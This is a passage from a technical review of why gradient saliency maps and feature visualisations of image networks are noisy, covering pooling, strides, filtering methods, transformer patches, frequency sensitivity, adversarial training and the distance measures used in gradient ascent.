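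The ResNet50 experiment can't separate the effect of max-pooling from that of strides, because average-pooling replaced both. VGG16, an older network that shrinks its feature maps only by max-pooling, provides a cleaner test. In VGG16, the gradient's spectrum rose towards high frequencies after max-pooling, while average-pooling left less fine detail than the convolutions did. Max-pooling with a stride of 1, which does not shrink the map, added less fine detail than the usual stride of 2, but a stride of 4 added no more than a stride of 2. Taking the maximum and shrinking the map therefore both seem to contribute to the high frequencies.

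Fine detail can appear in the gradient without any learning, as it did in the untrained networks. Training still had some effect in VGG16, where the trained network's convolutions smoothed the gradient between pooling layers and the untrained network's gradient had slightly more fine detail overall. Training may also add something at high frequencies even when the slopes are similar, since gradients with the same slope can have very different patterns.

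A pattern in a hidden layer does not always reach the pixels. Herdt and colleagues found strong checkerboards in the hidden layers of a ResNet34, but its saliency maps at the input looked smooth. Layers with a stride of 1 can dampen the patterns before they reach the input.

### Filtering the gradient

If the gradient's high-frequency content is mostly a by-product of downsampling, removing it should improve saliency maps. Muzellec and colleagues tested this with FORGrad, a low-pass filter that removes gradient frequencies above a cut-off. For each network and saliency method, they chose the cut-off that gave the best average "faithfulness" on 1,280 photographs, then evaluated it on 1,280 others.

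Faithfulness is the difference between an insertion score and a deletion score. For the insertion score, a program starts from an uninformative image and adds the photograph's pixels, beginning with those the map marks as most important. The score is high if the class probability rises early. For the deletion score, the program removes pixels in the same order, and a low score is better because it means the class probability falls early.

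| Saliency method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 → 0.36 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |

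The table shows faithfulness before and after filtering. Integrated gradients accumulates the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph. SmoothGrad, SquareGrad and VarGrad all compute gradients on noisy copies of the photograph. SmoothGrad takes the mean of these gradients, SquareGrad takes the mean of their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network that shrinks its feature maps with strided convolutions.

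On ResNet50, the gains are large for the simpler methods. RISE, which hides random parts of the photograph instead of using gradients, has the best score, 0.41, but it took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 0.89 seconds for the filtered plain gradient. On the vision transformer, most gains are small, which Muzellec and colleagues attribute to its lack of max-pooling and strides.

The filter can be very strong. In one illustration the best cut-off was 10, on a scale where 224 means no filtering. A 224-pixel image holds at most 112 cycles, so the scale seems to measure the full width of the band from negative to positive frequencies. A cut-off of 10 would then keep only waves of up to about 5 cycles. This would remove the stride patterns at 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles, but also about two thirds of the energy of an average photograph. The filter's success is therefore weak evidence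 of how much of the removed detail came from downsampling.

### Whether the removed frequencies are uninformative

Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the removed frequencies are uninformative and can be considered noise. Part of their evidence is a test that used the gradient to predict how much the output would change when an image changed by a small amount ε. Predictions from the filtered gradient were almost as accurate as those from the full one, and much more accurate than those from a gradient of zeros, a shuffled gradient or random noise.

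This result depends on which changes ε are tested. The predicted change in activation is a sum over frequencies, where each term multiplies the gradient's component at one frequency by the matching component of ε. A high-frequency component of the gradient therefore adds nothing to the prediction if ε lacks that frequency, however sensitive the network is to it. Gradient ascent uses ε = ηg, which contains every frequency of the gradient in phase. To first order, the activation then rises by η times the gradient's total energy, and each frequency contributes in proportion to its share of that energy. High frequencies therefore matter to the activation in feature visualisation. If half of the gradient's energy lies above the cut-off, filtering it out halves the gain from a step with the same η.

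The faithfulness scores are also open to doubt, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) still describes the verification of such maps as an open research question. Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off that maximised the same score on other photographs, so an improvement in that score is unsurprising. When they reported insertion and deletion separately, using random noise in place of the removed pixels, nearly all of the improvement came from insertion. For the plain gradient, insertion rose from 0.27 to 0.37, while deletion worsened slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09. Deletion worsened for five of the seven methods they filtered and improved for only one.

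Herdt and colleagues found the same mixed result with a different remedy. They averaged each strided layer's gradient over four copies, shifted by zero or one pixel horizontally and vertically, which cancels any pattern that repeats every two pixels. Total variation, which measures differences between neighbouring pixels, fell by 19.5% on average in their gradient maps. With DeepLift, a saliency method that compares activations with those for a reference image, the insertion score improved by 0.84%, but the deletion score became 16.2% worse. They saw a similar result with another remedy and suggested that the original network relies on fewer pixels because of its strides, so a map that smooths out the differences between pixels misses the ones that matter most.

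A smooth map probably does well on insertion because it uncovers a connected piece of the object early. A scattered map does well on deletion because it alters pixels all over the image, disrupting every part of it. Muzellec and colleagues checked for such biases by comparing a randomly placed smooth blob with the same values scattered over the image. Scattering improved deletion from 0.205 to 0.138 and hardly changed insertion. Faithfulness rose from −0.018 to 0.041, which they interpret as no apparent bias. But a randomly placed blob often misses the object, so this control doesn't show whether smoothing helps a map that already covers the object.

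Another score, μFidelity, removes random sets of pixels and measures how well the map predicts the resulting fall in the output. Filtering barely changed it (0.40 before and 0.39 after for the plain gradient). Muzellec and colleagues discount it because it favours high frequencies, giving 0.31 to the scattered random maps and 0.14 to the smooth ones.

Two of their other results suggest that the fine part contains information about where the object is. When they filtered the finished saliency map of a plain gradient instead of the gradient itself, faithfulness was again 0.28. This map shows absolute values, so smoothing it erases the fine oscillations but preserves their local strength. SquareGrad, which also shows strength regardless of sign, scored 0.36 without a filter, and filtering did not improve it. If the fine oscillations were equally strong everywhere, they should have made both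 maps worse. For SmoothGrad, however, filtering the gradient worked better (0.37) than filtering the map (0.32). The safest reading is that the exact pattern of fine oscillations is of little use for locating an object, but their strength may be useful.

### SmoothGrad and two meanings of frequency

Written out, SmoothGrad's average over n noisy copies of an image x is

(1/n) Σ ∇a(x + εᵢ),

where each εᵢ is random noise with standard deviation σ. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, this estimates the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the average of a over noisy inputs. More noise makes the map more stable but less specific to the photograph. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, recommend noise of 5 to 20% of the pixel range and about 50 copies. They consider it uncertain whether the fluctuations that this removes reflect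 real features of the network.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, which removes only what differs between copies and does not blur the map. If the noise makes each value in a max-pooling block the largest equally often, the average gradient is the same as with average-pooling. But the pattern (2, 1, 2, 1) from the strided filter is the same in every copy, so averaging does not remove it. This may be one reason FORGrad still improved SmoothGrad so much.

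In this literature, "frequency" can mean either how rapidly the output varies as the image changes or how fine the stripes within an image are. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies and that averaging over perturbations reduces them, and it appears to use the first meaning. The derivative of sin(ωx) is ω cos(ωx), so rapid variation in the output makes the gradient large and erratic, but this alone doesn't determine whether the gradient looks coarse or fine-grained.

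### Irrelevant features as a rival explanation

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) attribute the noise to the forward pass. Their networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if some path from it to the output runs entirely through positive values. Kim and colleagues argue that many irrelevant features pass through the network, so background pixels also receive gradient. Backpropagation then amplifies this noise from layer to layer.

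To test this, Kim and colleagues trained a network on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection after covering the top left corner of every image with a patch of random pixels. The patch was useless for classification, yet the saliency maps highlighted it. They conclude that saliency maps can be "untruthful". But in the version of the experiment with numerical results, the patch was identical in all images, so training did not discourage the network from being sensitive to changes there. The gradient may have correctly shown a sensitivity that training had never removed.

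Their remedy, RectGrad, blocks the gradient at every unit where activation times gradient is below a threshold. They evaluated it by replacing the pixels that a map marks as most important and training a new network on the altered images. A better map leads to lower accuracy across different amounts of replacement. RectGrad scored 0.5385, the plain gradient 0.5568 and a random choice of pixels 0.5562. The plain gradient was therefore no better than chance at finding important pixels on this test.

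The two explanations are compatible because they concern different properties of the noise. Irrelevant features can explain why there is gradient in the background, but not why it is fine-grained. Switching to average-pooling reduced the fine detail in the gradients of Muzellec and colleagues' networks even though the ReLUs remained, so ReLUs alone cannot explain that detail.

### Patches in vision transformers

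A vision transformer has no pooling between its layers, but it begins with a large stride. It splits the image into patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and applies the same weights to each, which is a convolution with a width and stride of 16. An image 224 pixels wide has 14 patches across, so a pattern that repeats in every patch consists of waves with 14 cycles across the image, or a multiple of 14, up to 112.

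Bacha and George saw this grid when they compared saliency maps for two ResNets and a transformer. Their maps show which parts of a training image influenced a later prediction, but use the same kind of gradient. Only the transformer's maps had a visible patch structure, and many patches looked almost uniform. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes finer texture in gradient maps for Swin, a transformer that processes the image in local windows. The texture lined up with the windows, though this was judged by eye and not measured.

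In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) identify a second source of instability in transformers. They write each layer as F(X) = L(X)X + B, where B is constant and the matrix L(X) depends on the input. In an attention layer, for example, L(X) contains the weights with which the layer mixes information from different patches. The derivative has two terms, L(X) and the effect of changes in L(X). The second term can be far larger than the first. If F(x) = s(x)·x with s(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x), the factor s(x) stays within 1% of 1, but near x = 1 the derivative swings between about −9 and 11.

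DAVE discards the second term. The first still contains grid patterns from the patches and from attention, so DAVE also averages maps over small shifts and rotations of the image and over added noise. It reverses each shift or rotation on the resulting map before averaging. The final maps are smoother and more stable, but because the discarded term is part of the true derivative, they no longer show how a small change to the image would affect the output.

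Downsampling cannot fully explain the noise in feature visualisations either. Fel and colleagues measured excess high frequencies in a vision transformer but not in VGG, which has five max-pooling layers. Their Fourier parameterisation may have suppressed the patterns from pooling, but the transformer's excess persisted under the same parameterisation, so it must come from something else, such as the patches, the attention layers or the learned features.

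## What trained networks learn at high frequencies

Downsampling cannot account for all the noise in visualisations, so some of it may come from what the network has learned. If fine detail helps to tell classes apart, training will make some units respond to it, and an image that activates those units strongly should contain fine detail. A unit's frequency sensitivity is how much its activation changes per unit change in one Fourier coefficient of the image. This equals the size of the input gradient's coefficient at the same frequency, so plotting sensitivity against frequency gives the gradient's amplitude spectrum.

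### A linear model of frequency sensitivity

If a unit multiplies each Fourier coefficient of an image by a weight and adds up the results, its sensitivity at each frequency is the weight there. Amplitude in photographs falls as 1/f, so if a coefficient at 1 cycle typically varies by 1, a coefficient at 10 cycles varies by only 0.1 and needs ten times the weight to have the same influence. If the correct label depends equally on every frequency when each coefficient is measured in standard deviations across photographs, the weights that best predict the label therefore grow in proportion to f, cancelling the 1/f fall in amplitude.

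Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty λ on the sum of the squared weights, which holds this growth back. Take one frequency at which photographs have variance τ and the best weight without a penalty is v*. If different frequencies are uncorrelated, as they nearly are in photographs, the penalised weight v minimises

τ(v − v*)² + λv².

Setting the derivative to zero gives v = v* × τ/(τ + λ). With τ = 1/f², the weight is v* multiplied by 1/(1 + λf²). Godfrey and colleagues derive this factor for a one-layer linear convolutional network. Weight decay penalises a weight of a given size equally at every frequency, but high-frequency weights do little to reduce the error because the coefficients there hardly vary, so weight decay shrinks them most.

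Multiplying the two effects gives

sensitivity ∝ f/(1 + λf²).

The shrinkage factor comes from Godfrey and colleagues, but the combined formula is an illustrative calculation that does not appear in their paper. Sensitivity rises in proportion to f at first, peaks at f = 1/√λ and then falls as 1/f. With λ = 0.01, for example, sensitivity peaks at 10 cycles and is the same at 100 cycles as at 1 cycle.

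To find the energy of the gradient, square the sensitivity and multiply by the number of coefficients in each ring, which grows as f. For a 224-pixel image this gives:

| Weight decay λ | Peak sensitivity | Gradient energy at 56–112 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at the highest frequency | 94% |
| 0.0001 | 100 cycles | 87% |
| 0.01 | 10 cycles | 35% |
| 1 | 1 cycle | 17% |

The same octave holds about 15% of the energy in photographs and 75% in random pixels. Without weight decay, the gradient of this ideal linear unit is therefore finer-grained than random noise. Very strong weight decay brings its spectrum close to that of natural images but never makes it smoother than a photograph.

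These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that every frequency matters equally. If a frequency's importance for the label fell as 1/f, the best weights would be equal before weight decay, and sensitivity would fall from the start. The model still shows that a steep natural spectrum has two opposite effects on a network. Useful fine detail is faint, so it needs large weights, but its faintness also causes weight decay to suppress them.

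### Sensitivity in real networks

Godfrey and colleagues tested whether sensitivity follows the training data in networks with nonlinear layers, which their theory leaves out. They used CIFAR-10 (photographs 32 pixels wide), ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes) and synthetic images with an adjustable spectrum. For each network, they calculated how quickly the outputs change along each wave, then averaged the results over validation images and rings of equal frequency. They did this for five copies of each network, trained from different random weights.

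Networks trained on ordinary photographs were generally less sensitive to higher frequencies. To check that the data caused this, Godfrey and colleagues also trained networks on photographs with the lowest frequencies removed. Sensitivity changed considerably, and in simple networks whose filters are as wide as the image, it resembled the spectrum of those photographs. The match improved with more layers and more weight decay.

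The theory explains the effect of depth through the penalty on weights. In a linear network, the overall weight v at a frequency is the product of the weights in the L layers, and the smallest penalty for a given v is L|v|^(2/L). The penalty for an overall weight of 0.01 is a ten-thousandth of that for a weight of 1 in a one-layer network, but about 40% of it in a ten-layer network. Small weights in a deep network therefore have a large penalty for their size, so the network does better to concentrate on the few frequencies that reduce the error most, which in photographs are mostly low.

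VGG networks followed the theory less closely. After training on filtered CIFAR-10 photographs, their sensitivity was lowest near the cut-off and higher on both sides of it, including at frequencies that the training images did not contain. In many cases the trained networks were more sensitive to those missing frequencies than untrained ones, so this sensitivity was not left over from the random starting weights. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that nonlinearities, small filters and pooling cause it.

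Most untrained networks, except the deeper ImageNette VGGs and the ResNets, had roughly flat sensitivity curves, which give the gradient the same spectrum as random pixels. Training on photographs therefore tends to make gradients smoother. This agrees with Muzellec and colleagues' finding that an untrained VGG16 had slightly more fine detail in its gradient than a trained one. Training can still contribute to noisy visualisations, but usually by removing too little sensitivity to fine detail rather than by creating that sensitivity.

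The predictions about depth and weight decay failed for ResNets, whose residual connections add the input of a block of layers to its output. The networks' sensitivity did drop at the highest frequencies after training on ordinary photographs, but depth had no clear effect, and more weight decay seemed to make sensitivity rise with frequency. Most modern vision networks, including transformers, have residual connections, so this is a serious gap in the theory.

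The training objective also affects how sensitivity varies with frequency. A contrastive loss trains a network to give similar outputs for related images, and the version that Godfrey and colleagues used also spreads the outputs evenly over a sphere. With this loss, sensitivity increased with frequency, even though the synthetic training images had most of their energy at low frequencies. Godfrey and colleagues suggest a possible explanation but have not proved it. If all weights were equal, the outputs would vary mainly with the coarse structure of the image and could not spread evenly, so the weights have to grow with frequency to compensate, as they do in the linear model before weight decay.

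In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) removed bands of frequencies from test images. According to Godfrey and colleagues, the resulting errors varied strikingly between datasets.

### How low-frequency sensitivity can give a high-frequency gradient

Networks are most sensitive to low frequencies, yet their gradients are full of high frequencies because there are far more high-frequency coefficients. Godfrey and colleagues' curves show the average sensitivity per coefficient, whereas the appearance of a gradient depends on all the coefficients together.

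A gradient can have a much larger share of its energy at high frequencies than a photograph does, even when a plot of the network's sensitivity suggests that it favours low frequencies. Suppose that sensitivity falls as 1/√f, so that the network is ten times as sensitive to a coefficient at 1 cycle as to one at 100 cycles. The energy per coefficient then falls as 1/f, but the number of coefficients in a ring grows as f, so every ring has the same energy. The top octave, from 56 to 112 cycles, contains half the rings and therefore half the gradient's energy, which is more than three times its share in a photograph. Sensitivity would have to fall as fast as 1/f for the gradient to look as smooth as a photograph.

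Research on adversarial examples fits this account. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2019), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, restricted their changes to low frequencies. Godfrey and colleagues report that such changes took fewer queries to find and transferred better to other networks. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, saw no similar benefit from restricting changes to middle or high frequencies. When a search can adjust only a few coefficients, it helps to choose the ones the network is most sensitive to. Plain gradient ascent can adjust all of them, so the many high-frequency waves to which the network is moderately sensitive have more influence on the result.

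Blurring a photograph removes waves at their natural amplitude, which is proportional to 1/f, so the effect of each removal on the output depends on sensitivity multiplied by 1/f. In the linear model this product is 1/(1 + λf²), which always falls with frequency, even where sensitivity rises. A network can therefore classify blurred photographs almost as well as sharp ones and still have a gradient that consists mostly of fine detail.

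### Small filters

*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) offers another explanation, based on the width of a network's filters. It starts from the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, which implies that a filter covering only a few pixels must respond to a wide band of frequencies. For example, on a row of 224 pixels, the smoothing filter with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ leaves a constant row unchanged and removes a wave of 112 cycles, but it passes a wave of 56 cycles at half its amplitude. A filter as wide as the image could pass a single wave and block all the others.

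This limit applies to one layer, but a stack of layers can get round it. Ten of these smoothing filters in succession reduce the 56-cycle wave to about a thousandth of its amplitude. Small filters therefore don't force a network to respond to fine detail. Ortega Caro and colleagues claim that, among the many solutions that fit the data, training tends to lead networks with small filters to ones that use high frequencies. They also state a theorem to this effect, but their experiments are more convincing, because the informal version of the proof relies on an upper bound on the size of the overall weights, which cannot show that the high-frequency part of the weights grows.

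In the clearest one, they hid a signal in the training and test images of CIFAR-10. Each class had its own fixed pattern of random numbers, which they added to the Fourier coefficients within a ring of low, medium or high frequencies. The high-frequency pattern was a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one, to allow for the natural spectrum. A network that learned the pattern could classify almost every image correctly. These are the test accuracies of linear networks with three hidden layers:

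| Type of network | Low frequencies | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Filters as wide as the image | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Small filters, separate weights at each position | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |

Without a hidden signal, linear networks of these types scored between 35% and 41%, so a score of about 41% means the network learned nothing useful from the signal.

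A fully connected linear network can represent any linear function of the image, including the one that the small-filter network learned, so its failure must come from how it trained. Part of the reason may be that gradient descent learns slowly along directions in which the data hardly vary. In the last row, the effect was much weaker when the filters did not share weights across positions, so small filters are not enough by themselves. Depth also mattered, since the small-filter network scored only 53.6% on the high-frequency signal with one hidden layer instead of three.

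The same pattern appeared in adversarial examples. Ortega Caro and colleagues computed the spectrum of the changes that fooled each network. The changes that fooled networks with small shared filters had more high-frequency energy than those that fooled the other types. This held on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits contain no useful high-frequency information. Small filters thus seem to make a network more likely to learn fine features when the data contain them.

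Vision transformers have few convolutions, so they should be less affected. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels on CIFAR-10 and compared them with a ResNet18, whose training they stopped at a similar accuracy of about 80%. The changes that fooled the transformers had more energy at low frequencies than those that fooled the ResNet18. Smaller patches shifted the energy towards higher frequencies, and giving each patch its own weights shifted it back down. The attack still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every transformer, which shows that adversarial examples can exploit coarse features as well as fine ones.

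This ranking is hard to reconcile with Fel and colleagues' measurements, in which a transformer's visualisations had excess high frequencies and VGG's did not. However, the ranking comes from an experiment that looked for small changes to 32-pixel photographs, whereas Fel and colleagues synthesised whole images using ImageNet networks. Finding a small change uses only the gradient near the photograph, while a long optimisation moves far from any photograph. The filter-width argument is well supported for small networks, but it doesn't predict which large network will give the noisiest visualisations.

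### Predictions that depend on fine detail

A network may be sensitive to fine detail without using it to classify photographs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for cases where a network does use it. They split each CIFAR-10 image into a part with frequencies up to a chosen radius and a part with the rest. Their best-known figure shows eight test images, split at 12 cycles. For each image, a ResNet18 correctly classified the original and the high-frequency part, in which a person can barely see anything, but misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost identical to the original.

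This shows that fine detail can determine a prediction, but not how often it does, because Wang and colleagues selected the eight images for this behaviour. When they split images using a method based on a common denoising technique, they found far fewer such cases. They infer that the fine detail the network uses is more than random noise.

A further experiment gives a better idea of how useful the two parts are. Wang and colleagues trained networks on only one part and tested them on complete photographs:

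| Radius of the split | Trained on low frequencies | Trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cycles | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 cycles | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 cycles | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 cycles | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Guessing would classify 10% of images correctly. All these networks classified at least 93% of their training images correctly, even when they saw only frequencies above 16 cycles, which for a 32-pixel image are only the corners of the frequency grid. Fine detail is therefore enough to memorise images but seems to transfer poorly to new ones. However, the test used complete photographs, which contain strong coarse structure that the high-frequency networks had never seen. This may have lowered their accuracy even if the fine detail was informative.

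Wang and colleagues connect their results to adversarial examples. If a prediction depends on fine detail, changing that detail can alter the prediction without a person noticing the change. Ilyas and colleagues had argued more generally, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), that adversarial changes may alter patterns that help to predict the class. On this view, some of the noise in a visualisation shows useful features that people cannot see.

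These experiments used networks that are small and old by current standards, but a recent experiment on a larger one suggests the same conclusion. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred test images before passing them to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large transformer trained to match images with captions. They did not retrain it. The test images came from a benchmark that includes classifications by people who saw each image for a fifth of a second. Most of the images were distorted, for example by added noise or altered colours.

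| | Original images | Blurred images | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Shape bias | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Error consistency | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Shape bias is measured with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. It is the proportion of decisions that follow the shape, among those that follow either the shape or the texture. Error consistency is the extent to which two observers make mistakes on the same images, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

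The blur had a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. In a 224-pixel image, this halves the amplitude of waves at about 17 cycles per image and cuts it to less than a thousandth at 56 cycles. The blur therefore removed almost all of the top octave, yet accuracy fell by only six percentage points. The fall suggests that the network had been using fine detail to classify some images correctly, and the higher error consistency suggests that people had not been using the same detail. Accuracy might fall more on undistorted photographs, because on this benchmark blurring also removes some of the added noise.

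Wolff and colleagues also optimised a filter for the highest error consistency, and it again passed mainly low frequencies. Its error consistency was 0.38, although they fitted and evaluated it on the same images. They attribute the effect to human vision, which passes little fine detail when a picture appears so briefly. Blurring helped most of the other networks they tried. Among the OpenCLIP models, it helped those with smaller patches most, which fits Ortega Caro and colleagues' result on patch size.

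Kitessa and Zhao divided the spectrum into 12 bands and used linear predictors to estimate, from the activations in a transformer layer, what share of an image's energy lies in each band. Because the predictors were linear, their accuracy measures how accessible this information is, not how much of it the layer contains. In two versions of CLIP and in DINOv2, a transformer trained without captions, accessibility was highest in the middle of the network. For the larger CLIP model on ImageNet photographs, the average correlation between predicted and true shares rose from 0.33 just after the image was divided into patches to 0.71 halfway through, then fell to 0.52 at the output. This rise and fall occurred in every band, including the highest.

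Information about fine detail thus survives deep into these networks. The low score at the start is weak evidence that the information is missing there, because energy depends on the squares of pixel values and the first layer computes only weighted sums of them. Kitessa and Zhao's results do not show that later layers use the information. A predictor could also succeed by detecting that a photograph is grainy or sharp, without identifying the particular pattern. A unit in a middle layer may well be responding to fine detail when its visualisation is noisy, but only an experiment that changes that detail can show this.

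### Spectral bias

"Spectral bias" is the tendency of networks to fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones during training. It concerns the function a network computes, and is distinct from frequency sensitivity. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) calls the function's rate of variation "response frequency", as opposed to the "image frequency" of patterns within an image.

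Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, in *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2022), varied the two separately. They added to the labels of CIFAR-10 images an error that depended on the image X:

S(X) = α[1 + sin(2πφ⟨X, V⟩)],

where α sets the size of the error, V is an image of a single wave and ⟨X, V⟩ is the amount of that wave in X. The number φ determines how rapidly the label changes as more of the wave is added, and the stripes in V can be coarse or fine whatever the value of φ. A function can therefore vary slowly along a very fine pattern, or rapidly along a coarse one.

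With φ fixed, the networks learned the error more readily when V was a coarse wave. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues give several possible reasons but leave the question open. Photographs vary more along coarse waves, so the training images may sample the function better there, or the small amplitude of fine waves may hinder learning. Convolutional networks may also favour coarse waves whatever the data.

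The order of learning links the two meanings. Wang and colleagues tracked how well a network classified the low-frequency parts of its training images. After one pass through the data, it correctly classified about 40% of the images with everything above 4 cycles removed. A second network, trained on shuffled labels, learned almost nothing from coarse structure, which no longer predicted the labels. It needed 300 passes to fit its training data as well as the first network did in 100. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network with correct labels learns coarse structure first because that reduces the error fastest, then learns fine detail to fit the remaining images. If so, longer training could make visualisations noisier, although their study did not test this.

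### Adversarially trained networks

The most direct evidence that learned weights affect the noise comes from networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training images. Adversarial training first searches for the change to each image, within a small distance ε, that most increases the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image.

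Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained one ResNet-50 normally and another adversarially. Starting from photographs or noise, they then used gradient ascent to maximise single units in the last layer before the class logits, with no penalty, filter or other device to make the images look natural. The normally trained network gave images that looked meaningless or barely differed from the starting image. The adversarially trained network gave recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs. A given unit produced the same kind of pattern from different starting images, and the pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

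Engstrom and colleagues obtained nearly identical results with ImageNet and with a simplified version that groups some of its classes into nine broad ones. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) repeated the comparison with a form of adversarial training that needs less computation because it finds each harmful change in one step instead of seven. The adversarially trained network's visualisations again showed clear patterns, though slightly simpler ones, while the ordinary network's looked like noise.

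Engstrom and colleagues used two networks with the same layers, strides and pooling, and made both sets of images with the same kind of gradient steps on pixels. The layout of the network and the way of measuring a step are therefore not enough to cause the noise, and the learned weights must matter too. Engstrom and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not report their spectra. However, Ortega Caro and colleagues cite a finding by Yin and colleagues (2019) that adversarial changes have lower frequencies for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones.

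A possible explanation comes from the linear model. The most harmful change of size ε to a linear unit's input is a scaled copy of the unit's gradient, and it shifts the output by ε times the gradient's length. Adversarial training therefore penalises the gradient's length, much as weight decay does, and suppresses sensitivity most at the frequencies where photographs vary least. If its effect were equivalent to raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01, sensitivity would peak at 10 cycles instead of 100, and the top octave's share of the gradient would fall from 87% to 35%.

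Suppressing high frequencies is only part of what adversarial training does. Wang and colleagues noticed that it made the filters in a network's first layer smoother, so they smoothed an ordinary network's filters directly by mixing each weight with its neighbours. Against a standard attack that could change each pixel by up to 3% of its range, this raised accuracy from 0.3% to 8.6%, compared with 40.3% for the adversarially trained network. On unaltered images, smoothing lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 63.1%, while the adversarially trained network scored 70.7%. The changes to the deeper layers evidently also matter, and they may be what makes the visualisations recognisable rather than merely smooth.

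Engstrom and colleagues' images also depict units of the adversarially trained network, which has learned different features from the ordinary one, so we cannot tell from them how an ordinary unit's visualisation would look without the noise. They tried the usual remedies on an ordinary VGG16, shifting and rotating the image during the optimisation. The results looked better than those of plain gradient ascent but were still much harder to recognise than those of the adversarially trained network. Ordinary visualisations may therefore be hard to read partly because of the features themselves.

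## Why the size of a step depends on how distance between images is measured

Plain gradient ascent can give a noisy image even if neither the network's layers nor its training favours fine detail. Suppose a unit is equally sensitive to every frequency, so its gradient has a flat spectrum. Each step then adds the same amplitude, say 0.01, to every wave. If the standard deviation of a wave's amplitude across photographs is 1 at 1 cycle per image, it is only 0.01 at 100 cycles. The step therefore moves the coarse wave by a hundredth of a standard deviation and the fine wave by a whole one. After ten steps the fine wave is far outside its natural range, while the coarse wave has hardly changed.

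The imbalance comes from using pixel values to measure the size of a change. A gradient that falls steeply enough as frequency rises still gives a smooth image, but for ordinary networks the choice of distance measure makes a large difference.

### Steepest ascent under a general distance

The gradient is the direction of steepest ascent for only one way of measuring distance. To first order, a small change d to the image raises the activation by gᵀd, the sum over all pixels of gradient times change. Scaling up d increases this gain, so "steepest" is meaningful only among changes of the same size. We can define the squared size of a change as dᵀMd, where M is a symmetric matrix that makes this number positive for every nonzero change. M sets how much each kind of change counts towards the distance.

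The steepest direction maximises gᵀd among all changes with dᵀMd = ε². With a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint, the derivative of gᵀd − μ(dᵀMd − ε²) must be zero, which gives

g = 2μMd, and so d ∝ M⁻¹g.

The gain is ε√(gᵀM⁻¹g), which is positive for every M unless the gradient is zero. All these directions therefore raise the same activation, even though they can look completely different.

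With ordinary pixel distance, which treats coarse and fine waves alike, M is the identity matrix and the direction is g itself.

The natural alternative is to measure the amplitude of each wave in units of its standard deviation across photographs. M is then Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of natural images, and the direction is Σg. When images are written as sums of waves, Σ is nearly diagonal with entries proportional to 1/f², so the step multiplies each coefficient of the gradient by 1/f². One factor of 1/f arises because a standard deviation is a smaller change at high frequencies. The other arises because this smaller change raises the activation less, so the step moves high-frequency waves by fewer standard deviations.

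A third distance is the largest change to any single pixel. It does not have the form dᵀMd. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the best step changes each pixel by exactly ε in the direction that increases the objective, so the step is ε times the sign of the gradient. Many adversarial attacks limit changes in this way.

Taking the sign of each gradient value tends to add fine detail. The gradient (1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5) from the first four-pixel example becomes (1, −1, 1, −1), which has no coarse part. A smooth wave becomes a square one with sharp edges, and 19% of its energy ends up at higher frequencies. The strided pattern (2, 1, 2, 1) loses its fine part instead, becoming (1, 1, 1, 1), because all its values are positive, but real gradients usually fluctuate around zero. *Feature Visualization* compares the three directions for one image and shows more high frequencies with the largest-change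 distance than with the ordinary gradient, and fewer after decorrelation, which amounts to measuring distance in natural standard deviations.

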